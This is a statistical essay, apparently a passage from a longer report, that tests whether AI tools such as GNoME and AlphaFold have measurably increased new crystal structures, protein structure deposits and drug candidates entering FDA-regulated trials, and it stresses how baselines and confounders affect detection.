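Some famous discoveries show up clearly in the data. In 1986, Bednorz and Müller reported signs of superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, in a copper oxide at an unusually high temperature. One family of these cuprates had no members before 1987 and then gained about 22 a year. In 1994, another group reported manganese oxides, or manganites, whose resistance changes a thousandfold in a magnetic field. New entries in their family rose from fewer than one a year to about 22. Park and Walsh also found that more than half of all cuprate entries date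 from 1987 to 1996, and almost three quarters of manganite entries from 1995 to 2008.

These jumps stand out only because Nguyen and colleagues counted each family separately. The ICSD now gains more than 16,000 entries a year, according to FIZ Karlsruhe's *New ICSD Scientific Manual 2025* (2025). An extra 22 entries would be about 0.1% of that, so a breakthrough as important as high-temperature superconductivity could leave the total visibly unchanged.

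Nguyen and colleagues examined the 378 families with at least 50 members to see how often a jump matches a discovery. They searched each family for the year with the sharpest contrast between the decade before and the decade after. All top 20 jumps were far larger than shuffled dates would produce, and nine matched textbook breakthroughs. The table shows seven of them.

| Family | Year of the key report | Year of the jump |
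|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery cathodes | 1980 | 1992 |
| Layered cuprate superconductors | 1986 | 1987 |
| Samarium-iron-nitrogen magnets | about 1990 | 1985 |
| Manganites | 1994 | 1993 |
| MAX phases (ceramics with some properties of metals) | 1996 | 2004 |
| Sodium cobalt oxides that turn heat into electricity | 1997 | 1999 |
| Dilute magnetic semiconductors | 2000 | 2005 |

The dates are approximate, and two of the jumps come before the report that supposedly caused them. The method also needs ten years of later data, so it is better suited to historical study than to early detection.

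The other jumps in the top 20 came from systematic surveys and bursts of applied chemistry. In one family of alloys, entries rose 73-fold, to about seven a year, because chemists were working through possible combinations of metals. A self-driving laboratory that did the same would produce a similar jump, even if none of its crystals mattered.

Smaller jumps would be hard to distinguish from chance as they happened. After the discovery of iron-based superconductors in 2008, one of the families involved went from gaining 1.5 entries a year to gaining 5. If 1.5 is normal, five or more will turn up by chance in about 2% of years. Applying that standard to all 378 families would produce about seven false alarms a year.

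Some breakthroughs don't show up in the number of new ICSD entries. From about 2010, physicists became very interested in crystals that they could peel into sheets only a few atoms thick, as they had done with graphite to get graphene. One family of these materials gained 0.4 entries a year before 2010 and 0.5 afterwards. The thick crystals were already in the ICSD, and physicists had discovered what thin sheets of them could do. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test the later boom in perovskite solar cells, because their data end in 2015.

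The same map of families can be used for a more specific test of AI's effect. Of the experimental structures published after 2010, 60.6% fell within a family that existed by then, compared with only 36.4% of the GNoME sample. If chemists started making crystals like GNoME's in large numbers, a larger share of new ICSD entries should fall outside the known families. If a tenth of new entries resembled the GNoME sample, that share would rise from 39% to about 42%.

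That wouldn't necessarily point to AI, though. The share within known families was almost the same, 35.8%, for a sample of theoretical crystals from the Materials Project, which come from conventional large-scale computation. Chemists would also probably start with the proposals most like what they already know how to make, which would weaken the signal.

### From crystal to product

There seems to be no comparable database of materials in commercial use, so evidence on the last of the three counts comes from individual cases. One case with clear dates is lithium cobalt oxide, which Mizushima, Goodenough and colleagues reported as a battery cathode in 1980. Sony brought lithium-ion batteries to market in 1991.

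ICSD entries for battery cathodes jumped a year after the batteries went on sale, too late to be an early sign of better batteries. Commercial success may have drawn chemists into the field, in which case the product partly caused the increase in new crystals.

One successful material can't establish a typical delay, and the many that never reach the market have no delay to measure. Still, 11 years is shorter than the roughly 20 that participants at the US Department of Energy's meeting estimated for research in general. If a crystal that chemists first made in 2024 using GNoME's predictions took as long as lithium cobalt oxide, it would go on sale in about 2035. A widely publicised study, since withdrawn, seemed to show that AI was already increasing the number of new materials and products at a large company.

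AI could produce results sooner by finding new uses for materials that factories already make. Such a discovery would need no new crystal, so it would not appear in the CSD, the ICSD or the COD.

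## Protein structures after AlphaFold

In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The release works as a natural experiment because it changed the field abruptly enough for outsiders to compare before and after. Anyone could use the tool for free, and biologists already deposited nearly all their published protein structures in one public archive, the Protein Data Bank. If a strong AI tool increases the amount of physical research, the effect should be easier to find here than almost anywhere else.

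### How experimenters use a prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its amino acids, and estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is. In 2020 its predictions came close to experimental accuracy in CASP, a contest that tests such programs on structures not yet published. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, have since put more than 200 million predictions online. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found nearly 41,000 papers that directly cite the main AlphaFold 2 publications.

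Most experimenters determine structures by X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), and a prediction can help with both. In crystallography, a detector records the brightness of the scattered X-rays but not their phases, meaning how the waves line up. Crystallographers need both to calculate the shape. They often take approximate phases from a similar protein whose structure is known, then correct the result against their own data. Without a similar protein, they had to do extra experiments, such as adding heavy atoms to the crystal. They can now use a good prediction in place of the similar protein.

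In cryo-EM, researchers freeze many copies of a protein in a thin layer of ice, photograph them with electrons and combine the images into a three-dimensional map. Where the map is blurred, the protein's chain is hard to trace by eye, so researchers fit a predicted structure into the map and adjust the parts that don't match.

Researchers still have to make the protein, purify it, grow crystals or freeze samples, and get time on an expensive instrument. If interpreting the data took a fifth of a project's time, doing it instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

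### Deposits before and after 2021

The table's deposit counts come from *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year*, published by wwPDB, the partnership that runs the archive. The exception is the 2025 count, which comes from *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, published by RCSB PDB, the partnership's American member. The counts of releases by method come from RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. Releases lag behind deposits because scientists usually ask the archive to hold a structure until their paper appears, as they did for 86% of the structures deposited in 2025.

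| Year | Deposited, all methods | Released, X-ray | Released, cryo-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10,957 | 8,577 | 216 |
| 2016 | 11,614 | 9,921 | 412 |
| 2017 | 13,049 | 10,067 | 563 |
| 2018 | 12,179 | 9,853 | 882 |
| 2019 | 13,377 | 9,618 | 1,451 |
| 2020 | 15,436 | 11,194 | 2,386 |
| 2021 | 14,573 | 9,237 | 2,951 |
| 2022 | 16,344 | 9,818 | 4,104 |
| 2023 | 17,064 | 9,582 | 4,576 |
| 2024 | 19,322 | 9,196 | 5,789 |
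| 2025 | 20,974 | 10,083 | 7,240 |

Most of the few remaining releases come from nuclear magnetic resonance, an older method that suits small proteins. Releases from this method fell from 431 in 2015 to 272 in 2023, according to RCSB PDB.

From 2012 to 2021, deposits grew by 4.8% a year, with a typical scatter of 4.7% around that trend. The year 2021 belongs to the baseline because most of the experiments behind its deposits began before AlphaFold's release. With ten past years, the multiplier t for a fitted trend is 2.31, and for a forecast four years ahead the square root in the detection rule is 1.41. On the logarithmic scale, the margin for 2025 is

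2.31 × 0.047 × 1.41 ≈ 0.15

so deposits had to exceed the forecast by about 16%.

| Year | Forecast from trend | Threshold | Threshold if the baseline omits 2020 | Deposited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15,660 | 17,860 | 16,860 | 16,344 |
| 2023 | 16,420 | 18,840 | 17,700 | 17,064 |
| 2024 | 17,210 | 19,890 | 18,590 | 19,322 |
| 2025 | 18,040 | 21,010 | 19,540 | 20,974 |

Deposits in 2025 ended fewer than 40 structures short of the threshold. That result depends on including 2020, an unusually high year during the pandemic, which makes the earlier trend steeper and noisier. Without 2020, deposits in 2024 and 2025 are clearly above the threshold. The high 2020 count also distorts simple growth rates, which average 6.3% a year from 2020 to 2025 but 9.5% from 2021 to 2025.

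The archive's growth has probably sped up slightly, but it may have paused in early 2026. RCSB PDB counted 5,306 deposits in the first quarter of 2026, 1% more than in an average quarter of 2025.

### Microscopes, the pandemic and money

More than four fifths of the increase since 2021 came from cryo-EM. Its share of deposits rose from 28.9% in 2021 to 45.3% in 2025, according to RCSB PDB. Cryo-EM structures increased from about 4,200 to 9,500, while X-ray structures increased from about 9,950 to 11,140. By early 2026 cryo-EM had overtaken crystallography.

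The cryo-EM boom started well before AlphaFold. Releases of cryo-EM structures grew almost fourteenfold between 2015 and 2021, as laboratories bought better microscopes and detectors. It is much harder to tell whether AlphaFold added to the boom, because the answer depends on how one extrapolates the earlier growth. A straight line fitted to 2016 to 2021 predicts about 4,900 releases for 2025, while steady percentage growth predicts about 17,300. The actual figure, 7,240, falls between the two.

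X-ray crystallography is a better test because its releases had stopped growing by about 2016 and predictions solve one of its main problems. It averaged 9,980 releases a year from 2016 to 2021, and the threshold under the detection rule is about 11,800. Releases in 2025 were 1% above the average, so there was no visible change four years after AlphaFold. They may still rise, because some of the extra structures deposited in 2025 are awaiting publication.

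Another check is the number of atomic structures per cryo-EM map. Researchers deposit both the map and the structure they fit to it, but some maps never get a structure. If AlphaFold had mainly made fitting easier, the number of structures per map should have risen. Released maps increased from 4,483 in 2021 to 11,692 in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's yearly summaries, but structures per 100 maps fell from 66 to 62. Laboratories may now deposit more maps for each structure, which would hide an improvement in fitting.

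The pandemic explains the 2020 peak better than it explains the growth since. Structures of proteins from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, made up 7% of releases in 2021. They still made up 6% in the third quarter of 2025, according to RCSB PDB, so they grew slightly more slowly than other releases. Europe accounted for about four fifths of the increase in deposits from 2019 to 2020. One possible reason is fragment screening, in which a crystallography centre measures one protein with hundreds of small molecules and deposits the results in a batch.

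Such batches of repeated measurements on the same few proteins can't account for the recent growth. The number of distinct proteins in a year's releases rose by 40% from 2021 to 2025, exactly as fast as the number of structures, according to RCSB PDB. RCSB PDB does list high-throughput crystallography among its reasons for the 2025 record, along with cryo-EM and AI-driven modelling.

Regional differences in deposits give a rough idea of the role of money. Just over half of the extra deposits between 2021 and 2024 came from Asia, where deposits had already grown by 84% in the previous five years. AlphaFold was free on every continent, so the difference probably reflects new laboratories, microscopes and grants. It could also mean that AI helps newcomers more. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) reports that AlphaFold benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities,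 measured by their share of publications in top journals, although that share can rise without any increase in the total.

### Comparing people who use AlphaFold with people who don't

Because many things affect the archive's total, economists have looked for comparisons within the field. The largest study, by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, covers five million academic publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. Google DeepMind supported it, but Innovation Growth Lab, where both researchers work, kept control of the methods and the report.

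Ampudia Vicente and Richardson traced the papers that cited three core AlphaFold papers, then the papers that cited those. They compared the people and laboratories in this network with ordinary structural biology and with three groups that built on other prominent advances: AI methods for predicting proteins, prediction methods without AI, and other new techniques in structural biology. Comparison with these three groups is useful because scientists who take up any successful new method may be unusually ambitious or well funded. For individual researchers, they also matched people whose records were similar before adoption.

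Researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% above the baseline, a larger difference than for the other advances. Their structures tended to be less similar to known ones but were resolved in less detail. Established researchers increased their work on disease-relevant structures by 137% but published only 2.5% more papers.

The evidence on applications is weaker. Papers that built on AlphaFold were about twice as likely as ordinary ones to be cited by clinical articles, but the researchers and laboratories behind them had no significant advantage. Research and researchers linked to AlphaFold were 23% to 34% more likely to be cited in a patent. The increase was similar for the other advances, so its cause isn't specific to AlphaFold.

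Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say that their design can't establish strict causal links. They also treat a past citation of AlphaFold as a sign of continued exposure, which overstates how much people use it. Scientists who already plan to solve a structure have a reason to consult AlphaFold and cite it, so some of the 45% may reflect those plans rather than AlphaFold's effect.

The archive gives a rough check on the size of the effect. If adopters would have made half of all deposits without AlphaFold, and it raised their output by 45%, total deposits would be 22% higher. In 2024 they were only 12% above the old trend, and some of that excess surely came from cryo-EM.

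### Why the studies disagree

Using data from 2017 to 2024, Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that the overall rate at which scientists determine protein structures by experiment had hardly changed. Researchers seemed to use predictions to help with experiments rather than replace them.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins instead of people. AlphaFold predicts some proteins well and others poorly, so if it affects experiments, the two groups should diverge after its release. Across 530,495 proteins, they found that deposits rose by 41% for those fully covered by usable predictions. Follow-up deposits, on proteins already studied, rose by 64%.

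A 41% rise is compatible with an almost unchanged total if laboratories moved effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. For example, if laboratories produce 100 structures a year in each group and then switch 17 projects, the counts become 117 and 83. The well-predicted group is 41% ahead, but the total is still 200. Mohnen and Gans interpret their results as a real increase in activity as well as a change of direction, but a comparison between groups can't by itself separate the two. The same problem affects comparisons between adopters and other researchers if they compete for the same microscopes.

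The studies also differ on whether AlphaFold leads scientists towards unfamiliar proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found more novel structures among adopters, while Mohnen and Gans found a shift towards proteins closer to existing knowledge. Hill and Stein studied biologists who use structures in their own research and found that basic research on proteins with no structure before AlphaFold grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one.

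Hill and Stein's result can be reconciled with Mohnen and Gans's, because research as a whole can spread to new proteins while experimental structures concentrate on familiar ones. A biologist who wants to know roughly where a protein's active site is can use the prediction to start work on a little-studied protein. A structural biologist gains more by finding out how a familiar protein changes when a drug binds to it than by confirming the prediction. The conflict with Ampudia Vicente and Richardson remains, though the adopters they studied may have been more adventurous to begin with.

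### When prediction replaces experiment

A good predictor, like a better choice of experiments, can push the number of experimental structures up or down. It makes some experiments easier, so scientists do more of them, and others unnecessary, so scientists stop doing them. If predictions replace a fraction r of the experiments and the remaining ones grow by a fraction g, then

new count = old count × (1 − r) × (1 + g)

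If AI answers a fifth of the old questions (r = 20%) and makes the rest of the field a quarter more productive (g = 25%), the count doesn't change. A flat series could therefore mean that AlphaFold had no effect or that it had two large effects that cancelled out.

The types of structure that scientists deposit can help to tell these cases apart.

| Type of structure | If predictions replace experiments | If predictions help experiments |
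|---|---|---|
| First structure of a protein that AlphaFold predicts well | falls | rises |
| First structure of a protein that AlphaFold predicts poorly | steady, or rises as laboratories switch to it | steady |
| Familiar protein bound to a new drug candidate | steady or rises | rises |
| Large complex of several proteins | steady or rises | rises |

The most informative comparison is between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins that have never had an experimental structure. The numbers of new complexes and drug-bound structures are less decisive, since they could rise either because predictions help with them or because laboratories have stopped working on easier targets. Predictions can save the most work on proteins without any known relative, which used to need extra phasing experiments, but AlphaFold also tends to be less accurate when a protein has few relatives.

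Both effects seem to be present in Mohnen and Gans's figures. If follow-up deposits rose by 64% and all deposits by 41%, first deposits must have risen much less or fallen. We would expect this if a prediction often replaces the first structure of a protein but makes later ones easier to determine.

Across the archive as a whole, the number of natural proteins gaining their first structure has barely changed relative to the number of structures released. It was about 31 per 100 both in the four years to 2021 and in the four years since. RCSB PDB counts these proteins each year by matching them to UniProt, a catalogue of protein sequences. The count rose from 3,903 in 2021 to 5,141 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 5% above the earlier trend, and it would have had to be about 34% above to stand out. Most AI-designed proteins have no UniProt entry, so a surge in their structures would raise total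 deposits but not this count.

The boundary between experiments that AI replaces and those it helps also keeps moving. AlphaFold 2 mostly predicted single proteins. Later versions handle complexes better, and since 2024 AlphaFold 3 has also predicted how proteins bind to DNA and small molecules. CASP has narrowed its focus to problems that deep learning can't yet solve well, according to RCSB PDB. As predictions improve, experiments that AI now helps may become unnecessary, so better predictions could raise the count of experimentally determined complexes now and lower it later.

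### How long the effect took to appear

Someone tracking only total deposits would not have seen a year above the threshold until the end of 2024, almost three and a half years after AlphaFold's release, and then only by leaving out 2020. Even that rise was more likely due to cryo-EM than to AlphaFold. With 2020 included, total deposits still showed no signal more than four years after the release.

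Comparisons within the field gave results only slightly sooner. A 2024 study by Yu, cited by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, found that authors who adopted AlphaFold received 8% more citations but did not publish more papers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's own estimate for experimental structures appeared in November 2025, four years and four months after the release, and the two studies that complicate it came out in 2026.

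Drug research seems to be responding even more slowly. Hill and Stein found no sign that, by the end of 2024, early-stage drug development had turned to the proteins whose structures AlphaFold was the first to provide.

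## Drug candidates entering human trials

Companies keep most early drug research private, but they must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on Americans. If AI were helping researchers find good compounds sooner, one would expect more companies to ask to start such tests. The number asking rose in both 2024 and 2025, but so far only back to its earlier trend.

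### From candidate to first dose

Most drug projects begin with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers look for molecules that act on it and improve the best ones over many rounds of synthesis and testing. The molecule they choose to test in people is called the candidate.

A manufacturer then makes a pure, well-documented batch, and toxicologists give the drug to animals to find a safe starting dose for human volunteers and see which organs it harms. The animals usually have to take it for at least as long as the volunteers will. Better design software does little to shorten these steps, though it may help researchers pick candidates that are less likely to fail them.

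The sponsor submits the results in an IND, along with a plan for the trial. According to FDA's *Emergency IND Timeline*, even an emergency IND for a single patient must describe the drug's manufacture, purity and strength, and give evidence that the dose is reasonably safe. For an ordinary IND, FDA has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, and an ethics board approves the trial, the first volunteer can take the drug.

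The number of investigational new drug applications (INDs) differs from the number of new drugs or new trials. One IND can cover many trials, and a company may file a second one to test the same drug against another disease. A drug first tested in people in China or Australia may not need an American IND until Phase II, or may never need one.

### Two FDA counts that seem to disagree

The FDA's drug centre counts the investigational new drug applications (INDs) it receives each calendar year. The table combines FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts, Calendar Year 2025* with the equivalent pages for 2016 to 2024. Commercial INDs come mainly from companies that hope to sell the drug, and research INDs mainly from academic doctors. The table excludes vaccines and gene therapies, which another FDA centre handles.

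| Year | Commercial INDs | Research INDs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 777 | 892 | 1,669 |
| 2017 | 836 | 836 | 1,672 |
| 2018 | 852 | 742 | 1,594 |
| 2019 | 928 | 750 | 1,678 |
| 2020 | 1,253 | 929 | 2,182 |
| 2021 | 1,259 | 809 | 2,068 |
| 2022 | 1,124 | 741 | 1,865 |
| 2023 | 1,062 | 662 | 1,724 |
| 2024 | 1,139 | 716 | 1,855 |
| 2025 | 1,210 | 750 | 1,960 |

The total rose by 14% from 2023 to 2025. Yet FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports "over 3,000" investigational new drug applications (INDs) for the agency's drug centre in 2025 and describes that number as comparable with recent years.

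The two counts almost certainly cover different things. The yearly pages leave out INDs that staff have not yet classified, biosimilars (near-copies of existing biological drugs) and expanded access, in which a doctor typically asks to give an unapproved drug to a seriously ill patient who can't join a trial. Biosimilars are too few to matter. FDA's *CDER Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts, Calendar Year 2020* lists only 14 INDs for that year. But FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* shows that the drug centre received about 1,980 expanded access INDs in the 2023 fiscal year, and almost as many in each of the two years before.

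Adding those to the 1,724 ordinary INDs of 2023 gives about 3,700. The increase of 236 since then is 6% of that total, so a figure as vague as "over 3,000" can't show it. The narrower count is better for tracking new drugs because the broader one includes applications to treat a single patient with an existing experimental drug.

Compassionate-use requests can also dominate IND counts. In the 2020 fiscal year, which included the first months of the pandemic, the FDA centre that handles vaccines and blood products received 6,292 emergency INDs for single patients, up from 141 the year before. These requests caused a surge in total INDs that was unrelated to new drugs.

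### How large a rise in INDs would stand out

Commercial INDs grew by 4.9% a year from 2016 to 2025, with a typical scatter of about 12% around that trend. Continuing the trend gives about 1,340 for 2026. On the logarithmic scale, the detection rule gives a margin of

2.31 × 0.116 × 1.21 ≈ 0.32

so 2026 would need about 1,850 commercial INDs, 38% more than the forecast, to stand out.

Most of the scatter comes from 2020 and 2021, when companies were developing treatments for COVID-19 and investors were unusually generous. Commercial INDs jumped by 35% between 2019 and 2020 and stayed high in 2021. Without those two years, the growth rate is the same but the scatter is only 3.5%. The forecast for 2026 becomes about 1,270 and the threshold about 1,410. The 2025 figure is within half a per cent of this second trend line, so the recent increases look like a recovery from the dip in 2023.

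The choice of baseline matters even more if the speed-up is gradual. If growth doubled to about 10% a year from 2026, the count would pass the threshold in 2028 with a baseline that omits the pandemic years, but not until the late 2030s with one that includes them.

Omitting those years is risky because another investment boom could push the count past 1,410 without AI's help. Funding for drug companies rose from $71 billion in 2023 to $102 billion in 2024, according to *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, a post from the health data company IQVIA (Roland, 2025). Some of that money may already have paid for the extra INDs of 2025.

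Going further back for more data introduces another problem, because the FDA changed which products it counted. The FDA's *CDER Original INDs Received*, which covers 1986 to 2006, shows commercial INDs rising 59%, from 391 in 2003 to 621 in 2004. According to the note below the table, the later figures include therapeutic biological products, which the FDA had transferred to the drug centre from another centre. The rise that coincided with this reorganisation is larger than any plausible effect of AI in a single year.

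### A pipeline that shrank on paper

Private databases try to count drugs before they reach the FDA. Citeline, a company that has tracked drug development since 1980, counts the drugs in its database every January. *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the number of preclinical drugs, those not yet tested in people, fell 14%, from 12,704 to 10,929. The total for all stages fell from 23,875 to 22,940, which the news site Fierce Biotech reported as the first decline in 30 years.

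Most of the drop was a reporting artefact. Citeline's staff normally review any drug whose record has had no update for more than a year, and remove it from the active list if development seems to have stopped. In 2024 they paused these reviews while the company rebuilt its computer systems, so abandoned drugs stayed on the list and inflated the January 2025 total. They resumed the reviews during 2025 and worked through the backlog. Nearly all the drugs they removed were preclinical.

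The number of new drugs added to the database barely changed, from 4,546 in 2024 to 4,488 in 2025. Together with the totals, these figures give a rough idea of how many drugs left the database.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the pipeline at the start of the year | 22,825 | 23,875 |
| New drugs added | 4,546 | 4,488 |
| Drugs removed (implied) | 3,496 | 5,423 |
| Drugs in the pipeline at the end of the year | 23,875 | 22,940 |

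If Citeline had removed the same number in both years, about 4,460, the total would have gone from 22,825 to 22,911 and then 22,940. That agrees with Lloyd's view that the pipeline has probably been fairly flat for a few years. Fierce Biotech also mentioned the change in data collection, but not in its headline. The "first time in 30 years" claim is doubtful too, since Lloyd's chart shows a tiny fall from 9,737 drugs in 2010 to 9,713 in 2011.

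New additions are therefore a better indicator than the total, but they depend on what companies disclose. Large drug companies usually keep a project secret until it reaches human trials, so most preclinical entries come from small companies. If a large company used AI to double its number of preclinical projects, the increase might not appear in Citeline's data for years.

### More drugs in Phase II

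The clean-up hardly affected the counts of drugs in human trials. Lloyd reports increases of 2.7% in Phase I, 9.1% in Phase II and 8.8% in Phase III. These figures count the drugs in each phase at a given time, so by Little's law they depend on both the rate at which drugs enter the phase and how long they stay in it.

If a drug spends 2.5 years in Phase II on average, the 3,586 drugs there in January 2025 correspond to about 1,430 entries a year. The count rose to 3,913 in January 2026. Sustaining that number would require either 1,565 entries a year or an average stay of 2.73 years. Lengthening the average stay by less than three months would therefore raise the count as much as a 9% increase in new Phase II drugs.

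The increase happened within a year, so the system was not in a steady state. About 327 more drugs entered Phase II than left it, which is 23% of a normal year's entries in this example. Companies may have moved far more drugs into Phase II than usual, or far fewer may have finished or failed.

Citeline's stock figures can't show which of these happened, but slower movement through trials probably contributed. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that trials took longer in 2025 and that the gaps between a drug's trials grew by three months. Citeline classifies each drug by the most advanced stage it has reached, so a drug that has finished Phase II and is waiting for Phase III still counts in the Phase II stock.

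The FDA counted 8,836 commercial INDs with some activity in 2021 and 9,527 in 2023, even though new ones fell by 16%. The total grew because 2,186 new INDs arrived in 2022 and 2023, while only about 1,500 became inactive. By 2025 it had reached 9,932, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity, Calendar Year 2025*. Someone tracking only this total would have missed both the fall in new INDs and the recovery.

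### Trial starts and China

Trial starts are a flow, like INDs, but they cover the whole world. Roland's 2025 post gives 5,316 trials started by industry in 2019, 5,302 in 2023 and 5,318 in 2024. The yearly number was therefore almost the same in 2024 as in 2019, over a period that included a pandemic and the arrival of AlphaFold.

IQVIA Institute's public summary for 2025 gives no total, but it reports small declines in trial starts in most areas of medicine, in line with a global fall in Phase I trials. Cancer accounts for 38% of all starts, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). Cancer trial starts fell by 4% overall but rose by 3% in Phase II and 4% in Phase III, so Phase I starts must have fallen by more than 4%. A wave of AI-designed candidates would appear first in Phase I.

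The latest figure comes from another company, GlobalData, which counted 1.3% more Phase I to III trials starting in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025 (Kartal Allen, 2026, *Clinical Trials Day 2026*). This increase is too small to mean much.

The total number of trials can also stay steady while the mix of companies running them changes. Companies based in China drove the 2024 recovery, according to The Consulting Report's *IQVIA Report Reveals Key Improvements in Biopharma R&D Metrics*. If the worldwide total barely moved while Chinese companies started more trials, companies elsewhere must have started fewer.

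Whether China's share is still growing depends on the measure. Chinese firms made up 19% of all companies developing drugs in 2026, up from 17% a year earlier, according to Citeline figures cited in *Efforts in drug innovation bear fruit as nation sees record approvals* (Li, 2026). The American share also rose, from 39% to 41%. China accounted for a third of the trials GlobalData counted in early 2026. But the IQVIA Institute found that companies based in China started fewer trials in 2025 than in 2024, while those in the United States and Japan started more. Lloyd found that the American lead in new drug candidates had widened, with 1,809 in the United States and 1,373 in China.

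More companies, public support and cheaper trials in China could increase the global count of drugs entering human trials without any contribution from AI. China could also affect the American figures. IQVIA Institute reports a record number of deals between Chinese and foreign companies in 2025. When an American company buys the rights to a drug that Chinese patients have already taken, it may file an IND to test the drug at home, which adds one to the FDA's count even though the drug is not a new discovery.

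### Which drugs count as AI-discovered

One way to try to solve the attribution problem is to count only the drugs that came from AI. The best recent attempt is *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract by Haque and Sai-Palm for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), they found 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials, and 60 of the drugs had completed Phase I. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, dates the data to December 2025, while the website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* dates them to July.

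Citeline lists about 9,450 drugs in Phases I to III. The 117 would be just over 1% of them, even if none had been abandoned.

It is hard to say how fast the number is growing. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an earlier study by Jayatunga and colleagues, which found that 75 such drugs had entered trials since 2015 and that 67 of them were still in trials in 2023. According to the tracker Medspark, quoted by IntuitionLabs, the number in development rose from about two dozen in late 2023 to more than 173 in early 2026. That would be a sevenfold increase, but the starting figure is only about a third of the 67 in the earlier study. Measured from 67, the increase would be 2.6-fold, and part of that could come from a looser definition of which drugs count.

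If the two academic counts were comparable, 42 more AI-enabled drugs would have entered trials in about two years, or roughly 20 a year. Even with the pandemic years left out, commercial INDs would have to exceed their forecast by about 140 to stand out. The specialist AI companies could produce that rise by themselves only if they increased their output about eightfold and filed all their INDs in the United States.

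All these counts depend on what qualifies as an AI-discovered drug, and there is no agreed definition. Neither the FDA nor the main American trial registry records whether AI helped to discover a drug. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, Jayatunga and colleagues included new molecules designed with AI, old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and compounds aimed at targets that AI had found. They searched the pipelines of specialist AI companies, so they would not have counted a drug that a traditional company designed with the same software.

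The definition of "AI-discovered" matters most for the few drugs in late trials, where the count could be one, two or three. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* counts only one AI-discovered drug that has reached Phase III, the lung disease treatment rentosertib, for which Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. IntuitionLabs adds GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI against a known target. A third candidate is the psoriasis drug zasocitinib. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists it as the closest to approval but notes that the "AI-discovered" label is disputed because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

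A strict definition of an AI-discovered drug, requiring AI to have both helped find the target and designed the molecule, would exclude most projects that use AI. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a small set of projects at young companies for which IQVIA had verified the use of AI. In the largest group, AI had designed a molecule, usually for a known target. In a smaller group, it had helped find the target, and it had done both in only a handful.

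People still did much of the work on AI-assisted drugs. The review *Computer-aided drug discovery* stresses that these drugs reached the clinic only after extensive medicinal chemistry, pharmacology and experiments. A count of AI-discovered drugs can't separate projects that depended on AI from those that would have succeeded without it.

The "AI-enabled" label will also become less useful as AI spreads. Once nearly every chemist uses AI in some way, nearly every new drug will qualify, and the count of AI-enabled drugs will rise sharply even if the same number of drugs enter trials as before. Total INDs would not have this problem because they don't depend on the label.

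### From target to first trial

AI companies more often advertise speed than numbers. IntuitionLabs collected the times in the table, most of which come from the companies themselves.

| Drug | Company | Reported time | Part of the project covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | under 12 months | exploratory research |
| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | under 18 months | finding the target and molecule |
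| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | under 30 months | target to Phase I |
| REC-1245 | Recursion | 18 months | biological discovery to candidate |
| GB-0669 | Generate:Biomedicines | 17 months | "from computer to clinic" |
| IAM1363 | Iambic Therapeutics | 2 years | start of project to first trial |

The companies' times aren't comparable because each company measured from a different starting point to a different endpoint. The conventional times used for comparison vary just as much. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives 4 to 5 years for the discovery work that took Insilico about 18 months, while *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* gives 4 to 6 years for conventional discovery. Yet *AI in Drug Discovery* gives only 3 to 6 years for the whole process from target to Phase I, including animal tests. By that standard, rentosertib's 30 months were 1.2 to 2.4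 times as fast as usual.

Companies, like the operators of self-driving laboratories, also choose which projects to advertise. Some of the fast projects may have been easier. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI-derived drugs rely on well-established biology. GB-0669 was an antibody against the virus that causes COVID-19, which thousands of scientists were studying at the time. A fair comparison would need conventional projects with equally familiar targets.

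Even if every company reported every drug that reached a trial, young companies would appear faster than they are, because their slow projects would not have reached a trial yet. Suppose projects take two, three, four, five or six years to reach a trial, in equal numbers, and AI makes no difference. Of the projects that began three years ago, only those that take two or three years have reached a trial. Their average is 2.5 years, while the average for all projects is 4. To avoid this bias, companies would have to register projects when they begin and report how many have reached a trial after each year.

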